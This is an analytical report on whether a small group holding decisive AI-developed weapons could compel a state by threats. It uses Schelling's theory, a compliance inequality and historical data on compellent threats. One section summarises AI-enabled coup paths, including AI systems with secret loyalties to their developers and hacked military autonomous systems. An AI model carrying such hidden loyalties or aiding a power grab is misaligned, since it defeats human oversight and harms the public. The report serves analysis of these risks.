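# Could a small group with decisive new weapons compel states by threats alone?

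## What does it mean for a small group to compel a state by threats alone?

Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone do something, stop doing something or give something up. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word for his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* because English had "deterrence" for threats that keep people from acting but no convenient noun for threats that make them act. States compel other states, and kidnappers and blackmailers compel families and firms. People are less familiar with the question of whether a small group could compel a whole state and go on to rule it, but the prospect of very capable AI is a reason to ask it.

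This report tests the claim that a few people could compel a state by threats alone if they had sole control of AI systems far stronger than anyone else's and used them to develop a cyber, biological or other weapon that no government could block or match. Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lasting lead that secures its holder's preferred outcomes against all rivals. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers. A future usurper might use robots instead, but only once somebody had built them in large numbers. A group with such a weapon would need neither soldiers nor robots. It would tell the government what it wanted and what would happen otherwise, and the government's own police, ministries and courts would carry out the demands. If the claim holds, the danger starts when AI can design such weapons, perhaps well before any army has robots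 it could use to seize its own capital.

The claim that a small group could compel a state by threats alone rests on a premise from Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, which he applied to nuclear weapons. He argued that in the great wars up to 1945, an attacker generally had to beat the enemy's army before it could do decisive harm to the people behind it, except when one side was hopelessly weaker, as Austria was when Hitler threatened it. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy without first defeating its army. The claim extends this reasoning from a state with an arsenal to a few people with something comparable. That is a big extension, because the nuclear powers Schelling had in mind also had armies, territory and diplomats.

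### Taking something and making someone give it

Brute force means taking or destroying what one wants directly, whatever the target chooses, while coercion works by influencing that choice. According to Schelling, brute force can achieve only what requires no collaboration from the victim. In his example from unarmed combat, a policeman can knock a man out, but to get him to jail without carrying him, the policeman needs a "come-along" hold, which hurts when the man resists and eases when he walks.

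Threats appeal to a small group because a state that gives in can carry out the group's demands itself. Ten people cannot collect taxes, run a power grid or command a police force, however good their weapon is, but a cabinet can order all of this done. Schelling noted in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, that a compellent threat can aim to make an enemy use its own authority on the threatener's behalf.

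A group that relies on threats alone doesn't control the government it depends on, though. In *Coercion Theory*, a 2020 introduction for military officers, Biddle stresses that the target of a threat always decides whether to comply, and in that sense holds the initiative even when it is much weaker. A state with a strong army doesn't have to depend on that decision. If its threats fail, it can invade, remove the government and enforce its terms, and Biddle argues that this possibility strengthens the threats that come before. A group with a terrible weapon and no army can't do this. If the government refuses, the group can carry out its threat or back down, and neither gives it control over any part of the government.

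Coercion also requires room for a bargain. The target must know what the threatener wants, believe that refusal will bring the harm, and believe that compliance will avert it. It also matters who suffers. Schelling's example was the early bombing of London in 1940. To the people under the bombs it was pure violence, but to Churchill it meant late trains and absent workers, and a few casualties were not going to decide his policy. Threatening a population therefore threatens the leaders who could surrender only if they fear for themselves or care enough about everyone else.

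### Why compelling is harder than deterring

Deterrence and compellence both rely on threats and differ mainly in who has to move first. Schelling illustrates this with two cars. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver from going through, because he only has to wait while the other decides whether to collide. To compel the parked driver to move, the second driver needs the nerve to approach so fast that he can no longer stop, while leaving the parked driver just enough time to get out of the way.

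A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a demand for action needs a deadline that the target can physically meet. The threatener also has to specify how much action is enough, because "go back", unlike "stop there", leaves open how far. Finally, the threatener has to give a believable assurance that a target that complies will escape both the harm and further demands. The target is being asked to give something up now in return for restraint later, whereas a deterring state proves its good faith every day that it doesn't shoot.

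Schelling's most difficult point for the claim that a small group could compel states by threats alone is that very destructive weapons suit deterrence better than compellence. A defender can use a tripwire to threaten destruction far out of proportion to what it protects, because if the threat works the charge never goes off. Threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves works much less well, because nobody quite believes the threat until the bomb has been thrown, and by then the damage is done. Compellence tends to work better through harm that starts small, continues until the target gives way, and then stops. The threatener must be able to bear the consequences for as long as that takes.

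President Truman's handling of Charles de Gaulle in June 1945 shows compulsion by threat at its best. French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it withdrew. Truman could cut off the supplies and later restore them without risking a battle between allies, and everyone could see how to end the pressure. A group that can only cause a catastrophe has no pressure it can apply and then lift, so a small group's ability to compel a state depends greatly on whether its weapon can do limited, reversible harm.

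The same group might find it much easier to deter a government than to compel one. A government can comply with "Leave us alone or we use it" just by holding off from something it has not yet done, but to comply with "Hand over the treasury or we use it" it has to act visibly and by a deadline. A group whose threats keep the police from storming its building could therefore still fail to make the government hand anything over, and it would be far from ruling the state.

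Threats can also work by either punishment, which means hurting the target, or denial, which means making its resistance fail. Schelling's power to hurt is punishment. The distinction between punishment and denial goes back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, and Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* uses it as part of a framework for studying the alliance. Schelling and Snyder wrote mostly about deterrence, but Biddle applies both methods to compellence, where an air force may bomb to inflict pain or bomb supply lines so that the enemy can no longer fight. Most versions of the small-group claim rely on punishment. A group that could switch off an army's communications would also have a means of denial, but the government would still have to conclude that resistance would fail and then give in.

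### Who the group might be

The wider worry is that a small group could use AI to seize power. The fullest account of it is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning, and they think the people most likely to seize power this way would be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. For a study of threats, it makes sense to sort these candidates by what they have besides the weapon.

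Leaders of an AI company start with money, computing power and first access to their systems' capabilities. Forethought expects fewer people to have that access over time. Rising costs and AI that speeds up AI research could leave one or two projects far ahead. Within those projects, security rules could bar most employees from using the most dangerous capabilities while a chief executive demands an exemption, and automated research could replace the human researchers who now need the models for their work. A few people would then have exclusive access, meaning sole control of capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. But company leaders have no legal authority over soldiers or civil servants.

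Officials and heads of state already have a claim to authority. They might obtain exclusive access to the weapons on grounds of national security and use them to threaten the legislature, the courts, a rival faction or a foreign government. Their success would be poor evidence that a small group can compel a state by threats alone, because a president with a secret weapon might get his way through the weapon, his office or the police who still take his orders.

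Outsiders who steal the capability or build their own come closest to a pure test of whether threats alone can compel a state, since they have no other power over it. Forethought mentions them only in passing, as terrorists or foreign adversaries who might get hold of powerful systems. Thieves rarely have exclusive access for long, if at all, because copying a model leaves the original with its developer. The developer, and perhaps the government, can use the same capability to look for a defence.

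Forethought worries that a small group with exclusive access to advanced systems could hide how capable they are, since no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do when its report appeared in April 2025. Concealment would help a group planning a surprise coup, but a group that wants to compel a state by threats has to reveal its capabilities and be believed.

### How much it might demand

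Whether threats "work" depends heavily on what the group asks for, and it helps to separate three sizes of demand.

The smallest demand is for a single concession, such as a payment, a prisoner's release, or a withdrawal like the one from Aosta. The target can make the concession once, by a deadline, and both sides can see that it has been made. Such demands suit a crisis because, as Schelling observed, a crisis that involves great danger over a few days can only end on terms that somebody can meet in a few days.

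A change of policy takes longer to compel, because the government has to keep complying after the immediate fear has passed. A group might, for example, require it to drop a regulation, end an investigation or stay out of a rival's war. Schelling argued that the threatener then needs either a threat it can renew or something to hold as security in the meantime. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the unreliable tribes of Gaul, so he did not have to send a new expedition each time he wanted obedience. A modern group would need its weapon to keep the state obedient month after month, while the state worked on ways to disarm it.

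The claim is really about the demand that a government surrender power. A head of government can resign in five minutes, but ruling afterwards depends on millions of acts of compliance by tax officials, officers, judges and engineers who never agreed to the surrender. The assurance problem is also at its worst here. A government that hands over its army, unlike one that pays a ransom, can no longer resist the next demand or hold the group to any promise, and its members know this before they decide. Pride is a further obstacle, because surrendering power is the most open form of submission. Biddle, drawing on the political scientists Robert Art and Alexander Downes, argues that compellence requires open submission and that threateners tend to underestimate how much a target cares about its reputation.

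A group's success with one demand is weak evidence that it would succeed with a larger one. A government that let a group extort a billion dollars from it rather than risk an attack might still risk the attack rather than give up power.

### What the coup scenarios leave out

Forethought's argument rests on three risk factors. Institutional leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants, whose reluctance has always limited rulers, with AI systems built to be loyal only to them. Developers could give AI systems loyalties that are kept secret from the institutions deploying them and passed on as each generation of systems builds the next. And a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities useful for a coup. Only the last of these fits a group that has a new weapon but no AI systems inside the state's institutions.

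The report then describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- A head of state or commander orders robots and drones to seize power, and they obey because their designers put that person's orders above the law.
- A developer activates secret loyalties in systems that the military has already deployed.
- A group with superior cyber capabilities hacks the military's autonomous systems, disables some and commands the rest.
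- A company or official secretly builds a private force, with AI doing both the design and the manufacturing.

Each path ends with the plotters in control of machines that can occupy a building or shoot a minister. In one illustrative scenario, a chief executive has his robot workforce build an army of tiny drones, uses them against key officials, and keeps thousands over the capital to put down opposition. Under Schelling's definitions this is brute force with coercion added, because the drones frighten people but also serve as an occupying army.

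Forethought also covers conventional seizures of power, in which AI supplies political strategy, propaganda or surveillance. In one scenario, a head of state launches a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the emergency to claim new powers. A group compelling a state by threats has to make a demand and reveal that it is behind the threat, but this leader does neither. Davidson and his co-authors say that their list of paths isn't exhaustive, and rule by threat alone is among the paths it omits.

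The omission matters because ordinary coups already depend on intimidation more than fighting, and plotters need a shared expectation of success far more than they need numbers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority can win. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath. If a tenth of the army takes the key buildings, keeps the senior commanders quiet and announces over the radio that the military backs the new leader, the rest may go along, since no one can tell how many others would resist.

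Even a very frightening weapon might not reduce the tenth to nothing, because the soldiers in Davidson's account do things that fear of a distant weapon may not. They hold the radio station, stand next to the general who might otherwise speak up, and show by their presence that other people are already obeying. An officer who defies an ordinary coup expects his own colleagues to arrest him, but a group with no troops can deter him only if he fears the weapon itself and believes the group would use it in response to his defiance.

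## When does a target do better to give in than to refuse?

A cabinet that receives a threat will give in only if refusing looks worse than complying. The compliance condition expresses this comparison as an inequality. Nobody has measured its terms for a real government, so the numbers below are illustrative and serve only to show how the terms interact.

### The compliance condition

A target's expected loss from refusing is p times H, where H is the harm the group threatens and p is how likely the target thinks that harm is if it refuses. A 40% chance of losing 100, for example, counts as a loss of 40.

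Giving in has a price too. The obvious part is d, the cost of the demand itself, including any humiliation. If that were all, the target would give in whenever d was smaller than pH, and any increase in the threatened harm would bring the group more, so long as the threat stayed equally believable. But a target that gives in may face further demands, and f stands for their expected cost. It may also suffer the harm anyway, because the group breaks its word, loses control of the weapon or decides that the target hasn't done enough. If a is the chance of harm despite compliance, this adds a times H. The target therefore gives in when

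d + f + aH < pH

or, with the terms rearranged, when

d < (p − a)H − f

The right-hand side is the most the group can demand. The threatened harm is weighted by p − a, the amount by which complying lowers the target's chance of disaster. If p − a is zero, complying makes the target no safer, so giving in isn't worthwhile however destructive the weapon is.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), describe much the same comparison as two questions a rational target asks: will the challenger follow through if I resist, and will it refrain from further demands if I comply? They argue that scholars have studied the first question at length and neglected the second.

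Both chances are matters of belief, so two ministers may judge them differently. Ellsberg (1968) concluded in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, successful blackmail is an art and logic cannot settle how to do it.

### How a worse weapon can win less

The table compares a group with a limited weapon to one with a far more destructive weapon but a less believable threat.

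| | Limited weapon | Far worse weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened harm (H) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of harm after refusal (p) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Chance of harm despite compliance (a) | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Expected cost of later demands (f) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of refusing (pH) | 40 | 50 |
| Cost of giving in, before the demand itself (f + aH) | 20 | 40 |
| Demands that succeed | under 20 | under 10 |

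The group with the second weapon can do ten times the damage but can win demands only half as large. Refusing that group carries a larger expected loss, 50 rather than 40, but so does giving in, because even a 3% chance of harm despite compliance adds 30 when the harm is 1,000. If targets fully believed both groups' promises not to harm those who comply, the group with the limited weapon would win demands under 30 and the group with the worse one would win demands under 40.

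A very destructive weapon also makes the outcome sensitive to small changes in belief. In the right-hand column, raising p by one percentage point doubles the ceiling from 10 to 20, while raising a by the same amount lowers it to zero.

The example assumes that the target thinks the worse weapon is much less likely to be used. With the left-hand column's probabilities, the worse weapon would win demands up to 290. Ellsberg gives one reason to expect p to fall: carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which gives the threat a built-in implausibility. Schelling illustrates another with a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is hidden, and the mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat can't tell them. A group that wants to rule a country through its ministries has the same problem,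 since wrecking the country would destroy what the group is demanding. Neither argument gives a value for p, though, and a group that would gladly see the country destroyed might combine a high H with a high p.

### What a demand for action adds to the price

The same inequality covers deterrence, and the reasons for thinking compellence harder appear in it as changes to particular terms.

The threatener has to make the first move, and the target may doubt that it will, which lowers p. Schelling describes the ideal compellent action as one that its initiator cannot stop once begun, that does little harm if the target complies and great harm if it doesn't, and that ends automatically on compliance. In the model, p would then be close to 1 and a close to 0. He found it hard to name significant international events of this kind. If either side can stop the action in time, the target may hope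 that the threatener will lose its nerve first.

Compliance also invites further demands, which raises f. Schelling points out that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States could have got the Soviet missiles out and then made further demands about the anti-aircraft batteries. Cebul and colleagues suggest that targets fear this more when the next dispute is likely to resemble the present one, because a concession now reveals how they will behave then. Other would-be extortionists may also be watching, and *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which analyses extortion as a two-player game, notes that what a concession signals can matter beyond a single encounter.

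Political scientists disagree about how the fear of further demands leads to refusal. Todd Sechser argues that weak states resist strong ones partly to earn a reputation for toughness that will discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the target expects intolerable demands whatever it does and so keeps what it can for as long as it can. A group making threats might satisfy the kind of target Cebul and colleagues describe by promising restraint, if the target believed the promise, but a target worried about its reputation with other challengers could still refuse.

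Honour raises d, and the threat itself can put honour at stake. In the 1950s the United States had an unwanted commitment to Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's forces held. Schelling thought that nearly everyone in Washington would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it. But Secretary of State Dulles said that evacuating the island under duress would do the country too much harm, and more Chinese pressure always produced more determination to stay. A threatener can lower d by making its demands privately, or vaguely enough for the target to comply without visibly surrendering. That might help a group that wants an investigation dropped, but it won't help a group that wants to govern.

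Loss aversion also affects d. People tend to dislike losing something more than they like gaining something of equal value, and they will often gamble to avoid a certain loss. To meet a compellent demand, a target usually has to give up something it already has, whereas a deterrent threat usually requires it to forgo something it doesn't have. But loss aversion is a weaker basis than fear of further demands for predicting what a cabinet would do, because in the research that Cebul and colleagues cite, political elites are less prone than the public to take risks to avoid losses.

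### Threats that leave something to chance

If carrying out a threat would also be a disaster for the threatener, a rational threatener would never choose to do it, and the target should put p near zero. Schelling (1980) describes a way around this in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. The threatener can start a process that might get out of hand, and the target can take the risk seriously because the disaster could happen without anyone choosing it. Brinkmanship is a contest of this kind, in which both sides tolerate a rising shared risk until one finds it too high.

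The American blockade of Cuba is an example. It could not remove the missiles by itself, but it risked a clash between the US Navy and Soviet merchant ships, and nobody could be sure where that would lead. Schelling stresses that the Soviet government could still order the ships to turn back. It had about two days to do so, and it did.

Brinkmanship might suit a group whose flat threats nobody believes. Suppose the group creates a 1% chance of disaster each day until the government complies. A government that holds out for 30 days until the group gives up runs a total risk of about 26%, while one that complies within ten days runs a risk of about 10%. With H at 1,000 and f at 10, the group can win demands that mean a loss of up to roughly 150 for the government, compared with 10 in the table.

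The advantage of giving in shrinks as compliance takes longer, and a demand that takes 30 days to meet exposes the government to as much risk as refusing for 30 days. The group is also exposed to the danger it creates. It must be able to stop the process once the government complies, because otherwise complying gains the government nothing. But if the group can plainly call everything off, the government may wait for it to do so.

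### Whether the target believes the promise

Strong threats are often hard to combine with believable promises. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma and argues that even severe, highly credible threats can fail when the target doubts that compliance will spare it. He extended the argument in his book *The Art of Coercion*. Its conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that the dilemma arises because the steps that make a threat more severe and credible also undermine the promise to spare a target that complies.

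Cebul and colleagues argue that a stronger challenger's threat is easier to believe because the challenger is more likely to win a fight. But a stronger challenger is also more willing to start another dispute, so the target suspects that more demands will follow. The researchers expect a record of restraint towards past targets to reduce this suspicion somewhat.

A preregistered online experiment tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. In the scenario, China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the scenario took this to mean provocations against nearby American forces.

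The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also varied whether China had kept a 2020 deal with Vietnam dividing another group of islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Acting as policy advisers, respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat, and how likely it was to contest the American military presence even if it got the islands. They also chose a response on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

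Chinese superiority made the threat more credible by about 0.40 on a five-point scale and the assurance less credible by about 0.18. The record of restraint made the assurance more credible by about 0.34 and had no detectable effect on the credibility of the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. So a record of restraint could apparently make a challenger more trustworthy without making it look weaker.

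More power still helped China on balance, because it made China's threat more believable by a larger margin than it made its assurance less believable. This is evidence against a general rule that stronger coercers do worse. But Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent initially thought China was as likely as not to follow through, which left plenty of room for power to make the threat more convincing. They suggest that when a target already believes the threat, extra power may mostly weaken the assurance. A group that had just demonstrated a devastating weapon could face such a target.

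The experiment is good evidence that people weigh promises as well as threats, but much weaker evidence about how a cabinet would respond to a small group's threats. The respondents were members of the public, although a subset chosen to resemble political elites gave similar results. The islands weren't American, and the threatened harm was harassment at sea. Respondents could also judge China by its history with Vietnam, while a newly armed group might have no record of restraint.

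### From a ransom to the surrender of power

A single concession meets the condition most easily. With the limited weapon in the table, a demand that means a loss of 15 for the government succeeds. But if the government expects the group to make more demands, and f rises from 10 to 20, the same demand fails. Demands for money are especially prone to this problem because the group can ask again next month. A demand to release one particular prisoner is harder to repeat.

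A change of policy mainly raises *a*, because each month of compliance brings another chance of an accident or a dispute over whether the government has done enough. Schelling notes that compliance is harder to judge when the demand is for a result rather than a specific action. A government told to reduce corruption may try and fail, or succeed without trying. "Repeal this regulation" is therefore a better compellent demand than "make sure nobody interferes with our company", because a government that honestly tries to meet the second demand can be almost as exposed as one that refuses.

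Surrendering power raises d, f and a together. International relations theorists call it a commitment problem when a deal would shift power so sharply that nobody could enforce the deal afterwards.

Leaders who faced much smaller losses have worried that giving in would not protect them. In 2002 and 2003 the United States demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but wouldn't promise that he could stay in power if he did, and he had little reason to comply if he expected it to remove him anyway. Before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, but in 2011 it intervened militarily against his regime. Cebul and colleagues cite both cases, and suggest that fear of prosecution after a transition may also have discouraged Venezuela's rulers from leaving office.

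Suppose that a government loses 300 by giving up power and expects to lose another 200 to later demands. If the threatened harm is 1,000, it should surrender only if doing so cuts the chance of disaster by more than 50 percentage points. If the harm is 10,000, a cut of just over five points is enough. Under this model, then, a government may do better to surrender if the threat is terrible enough. But the second calculation assumes that f, the loss to later demands, stays at 200 even though the weapon is ten times worse, and a disarmed government would have no obvious way to keep those demands that low. Whether the group could keep its promises for years is a separate question.

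The costs of yielding and refusing may also fall on different people. Schelling warned that rulers can have everything to lose and little to save by yielding, even when their country would be better off, and that compliance may then require a revolt. He called Hitler uncoercible but thought some of his generals could be coerced. They plotted against him and failed. A group threatening such a ruler would have to frighten people around him who could remove him, and then hope his successor would hand over the country.

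## How often have states with superior weapons got their way by threats?

The compliance condition implies that a more destructive weapon can win less than a milder one if the target doubts that its owner would use it. Researchers have counted the results of threats between states since 1918, which provides a rough check on this. Every challenger in the count was a state, not a small group, but the results do show how often militarily superior challengers got their way.

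### 210 threats between states

Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit and the change material, so a demand to recognise the loss of land the challenger had already seized did not qualify. Sechser left out threats between states already at war, which excludes Japan in 1945, and all threats by or against rebels and terrorists. He kept apparent bluffs, and ultimatums that the challenger may have wanted the target to reject, because targets often couldn't tell them from sincere threats at the time. Few threats carried an explicit deadline, although Schelling thought compellence needed one. Sechser suggests that leaders often prefer to keep their options open.

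Targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4%. A threat doesn't count as a success if the target refused and the challenger then took what it wanted. The threat against Iraq in 1991, for example, counts as a failure because Saddam Hussein rejected the demand to leave Kuwait, even though the American-led coalition then drove Iraq out. Sechser compares his 41.4% with the success rates of about 59% and 50% found in two studies of deterrent threats on behalf of a third state. The gap fits the idea that compelling is harder than deterring, though he calls the comparison tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

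Sechser also compared success rates by the challenger's strength and by what it did after making the demand:

| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
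| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger challengers did worse, and those with a nuclear advantage did much worse, winning full compliance in only six of 33 attempts. Sechser judges that only one of those six threats, the Soviet threat to France during the Suez crisis of 1956, can plausibly be said to have invoked nuclear weapons. Challengers succeeded more often when they made a show of force by mobilising troops or holding conspicuous manoeuvres after making their demand.

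### Why strong states might only look unpersuasive

The correlations in the table don't show that acquiring weapons makes a state less persuasive. States choose when to threaten and when to give in, which can create a selection effect, where the cases in the data differ systematically from those left out.

When researchers count only threats, a powerful state could look worse at compellence than a weaker one even if it is far better at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong state wants something from each of 100 neighbours. Seventy expect a threat and give in before the state threatens anyone. It threatens the other 30, which are the most stubborn, and six comply. Its recorded success rate is 20%, although it got its way 76 times. A weaker state that wanted the same things might threaten only the 20 neighbours least likely to resist and win over nine, for a recorded rate of 45%.

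The political scientist James Fearon developed a general version of this argument in the 1990s. States look at visible strength and interests before they enter a crisis, and those that expect to lose tend to stay out. The states that do enter are therefore fairly well matched, and the balance of power visible at the start no longer predicts which of them will back down.

The large gap in success rates between threats with and without a show of force needs the same caution. Troop movements may convince a target that the challenger is serious, but a challenger that cares a great deal about the issue is also more likely to mobilise. Sechser's data include half-hearted threats by states that hoped for an easy win and moved no troops. Some of those threats would probably have failed even with troop movements.

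### The argument over nuclear advantage

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear superiority helps a state get its way. In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a state was more likely to prevail in a crisis if it had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, and that this advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had them. Matthew Kroenig (2013) looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal won more often. Kroenig argues that the state with less to lose in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one, and that its opponent knows this.

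Sechser and his co-author Matthew Fuhrmann hold the opposing view. An article of theirs and Kroenig's article appeared in the same journal issue in January 2013 and reached opposite conclusions. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, described them as two of the most widely discussed statistical studies in the field.

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) re-examined the 210 threats using a stricter test, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in 20% of cases and others in 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, against 33% otherwise. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes, shows of force and the two sides' history of conflict, they estimated a 29% chance of success for a nuclear-armed challenger and 41% for one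 without nuclear weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that nuclear weapons don't help states compel others, which is a weaker claim than that the weapons make it harder.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this result by what nuclear weapons can and can't do. A state usually wants land, people or a change of policy. A bomb can't seize a city intact or find a hostage, so it adds little to the threat of taking things by force. It can inflict terrible punishment, but a state that used it to win an ordinary dispute would face sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and that state's own survival is rarely at stake. Despite its nuclear arsenal, the United States failed to get Iran to release the embassy hostages in 1979 or the Taliban to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001.

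Nuclear-armed states also rarely ran risks to make such threats believable, contrary to what Schelling's theory of brinkmanship would suggest. They made shows of force in about 78% of their cases, compared with 74% for other challengers. Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two of the failed attempts. They argue that leaders prefer to keep control of a crisis.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Beardsley and Asal, and also Kroenig, used a database of international crises. According to an analysis that Sechser and Fuhrmann cite, about 85% of those crises involved no coercive threat. For example, in 1964 Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages from rebels in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the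 Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann have the stronger argument here, at least on the question of compellence. Kroenig's result might still be evidence about who comes out ahead in disputes between nuclear powers.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested for selection effects. If nuclear-armed states failed because they picked harder fights, a larger share of their demands should have concerned territory or leadership, which targets guard most closely. The share was 51%, compared with 72% for other states. A statistical model that jointly estimated who makes threats and whose threats succeed didn't change the result. These tests make it less likely that selection hides a large nuclear advantage, but no model can account for every concession that a frightened government made before anyone threatened it.

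In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser raise the more basic objection that neither side's statistics test nuclear threats. By their definition, only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involved a nuclear threat. The proportion was 6% in Beardsley and Asal's cases and 17% in Kroenig's. In most of the disputes, nobody expected the bomb to matter. A group whose only asset was a terrible weapon would have to threaten to use it, so the 18.2% success rate in Sechser's table is a poor guide to the group's chances.

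The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) addresses the belief that a bigger or better arsenal gives a state leverage even when its rival can retaliate. But a state facing a group with exclusive access to decisive new weapons might have no comparable means of retaliation. In that case, a nuclear power facing a non-nuclear one is the better comparison.

### Threats the target didn't see coming

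In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) divide nuclear threats by whether the target had a chance to avoid them. If a government enters a crisis knowing that its opponent may threaten nuclear attack, it has already taken the opponent's arsenal into account. Both sides are then likely to be committed, and the outcome depends on what each learns about the other's resolve during the crisis. If the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, the government has to weigh a danger it left out of its earlier decisions, so a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat.

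The draft lists ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and classifies three as having contributed to the target's compliance, a success rate of 30%. The abstract of the published article does not give these figures.

| Threat | Demand | A surprise? | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Japan, 1945 | Surrender unconditionally | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet Union to Britain and France, 1956 | Leave the Suez Canal area | Yes | No |
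| Soviet Union to Western powers, 1958 | Leave West Berlin | No | No |
| Soviet Union to Western powers, 1961 | Leave West Berlin | No | No |
| United States to Soviet Union, 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | In part | Yes |
| Soviet Union to China, June 1969 | Resume border talks | No | No |
| Soviet Union to China, August 1969 | Resume border talks | No | Yes |
| United States to Soviet Union and North Vietnam, 1969 | End the Vietnam War | No | No |
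| United States to Egypt, 1973 | Drop a request for superpower troops | Yes | No |
| India to Pakistan, 2001–02 | Stop supporting militants and hand over suspects | No | No |

If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprises succeeded, compared with one of the other six threats. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but reclassifying a single case would change the rates a great deal. Sechser and Fuhrmann classify Suez as a success because Britain and France withdrew, but Downes and Glaser attribute the withdrawal to American economic pressure.

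The Suez threat shows that a surprise threat can fail. For a week after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, the Soviet leaders were busy crushing the Hungarian uprising and stayed out of the crisis. Then Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to London and Paris raising the prospect of attack by "rocket weapons". The British and French governments had to judge a threat from a state that had only just entered the crisis, had less at stake than they did and, according to Downes and Glaser, could not strike either country with nuclear weapons. They took it for a bluff, and Soviet records later confirmed that it was one.

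The Soviet Union did better against China in 1969, on its second attempt. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, Moscow wanted Beijing to return to border talks. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but Mao Zedong still refused because he didn't believe Moscow cared enough about the border to attack the real ones. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and the head of the CIA told the press about these enquiries. China's leaders ordered the evacuation of big cities, mobilised troops in the border provinces and, on 7 October, agreed to talk. The threat had become believable, but the demand was also very small. Once the talks began, China made no concessions on the border.

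The Cuban crisis of 1962 ended in a trade. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, while Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had expected to get his missiles into place before anyone noticed, which is why Downes and Glaser count the American threat as partly a surprise. He decided to withdraw before he heard that American forces had moved to their second-highest level of alert. He did so because he believed that American forces were about to invade the island and that a conventional war there would become a nuclear one. The nuclear danger was therefore real to him largely because the United States had an army that could invade.

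Since the end of Sechser's data, the war in Ukraine has brought nuclear threats back. Perkovich (2026) writes in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* that when Russia faced a devastating loss around Kherson in the autumn of 2022, concern about nuclear risk reached a level unknown since the Cuban missile crisis. Ukraine retook the city that November. Downes and Glaser list no Russian compellent threat from this war, but they warn in their draft that Moscow might make one if it were losing, and that such a threat could win limited concessions.

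### Japan in 1945

Japan is the only country on the list that gave up control of its own government. On 26 July 1945 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender and threatened "prompt and utter destruction", without saying how. Japan's leaders did not know the atomic bomb existed. On 6 August an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima and killed at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. President Truman then told Japan to accept the terms or expect more attacks from the air. On 9 August a second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki, and on the same day Soviet forces invaded Manchuria, which Japan occupied. Japan surrendered on 15 August.

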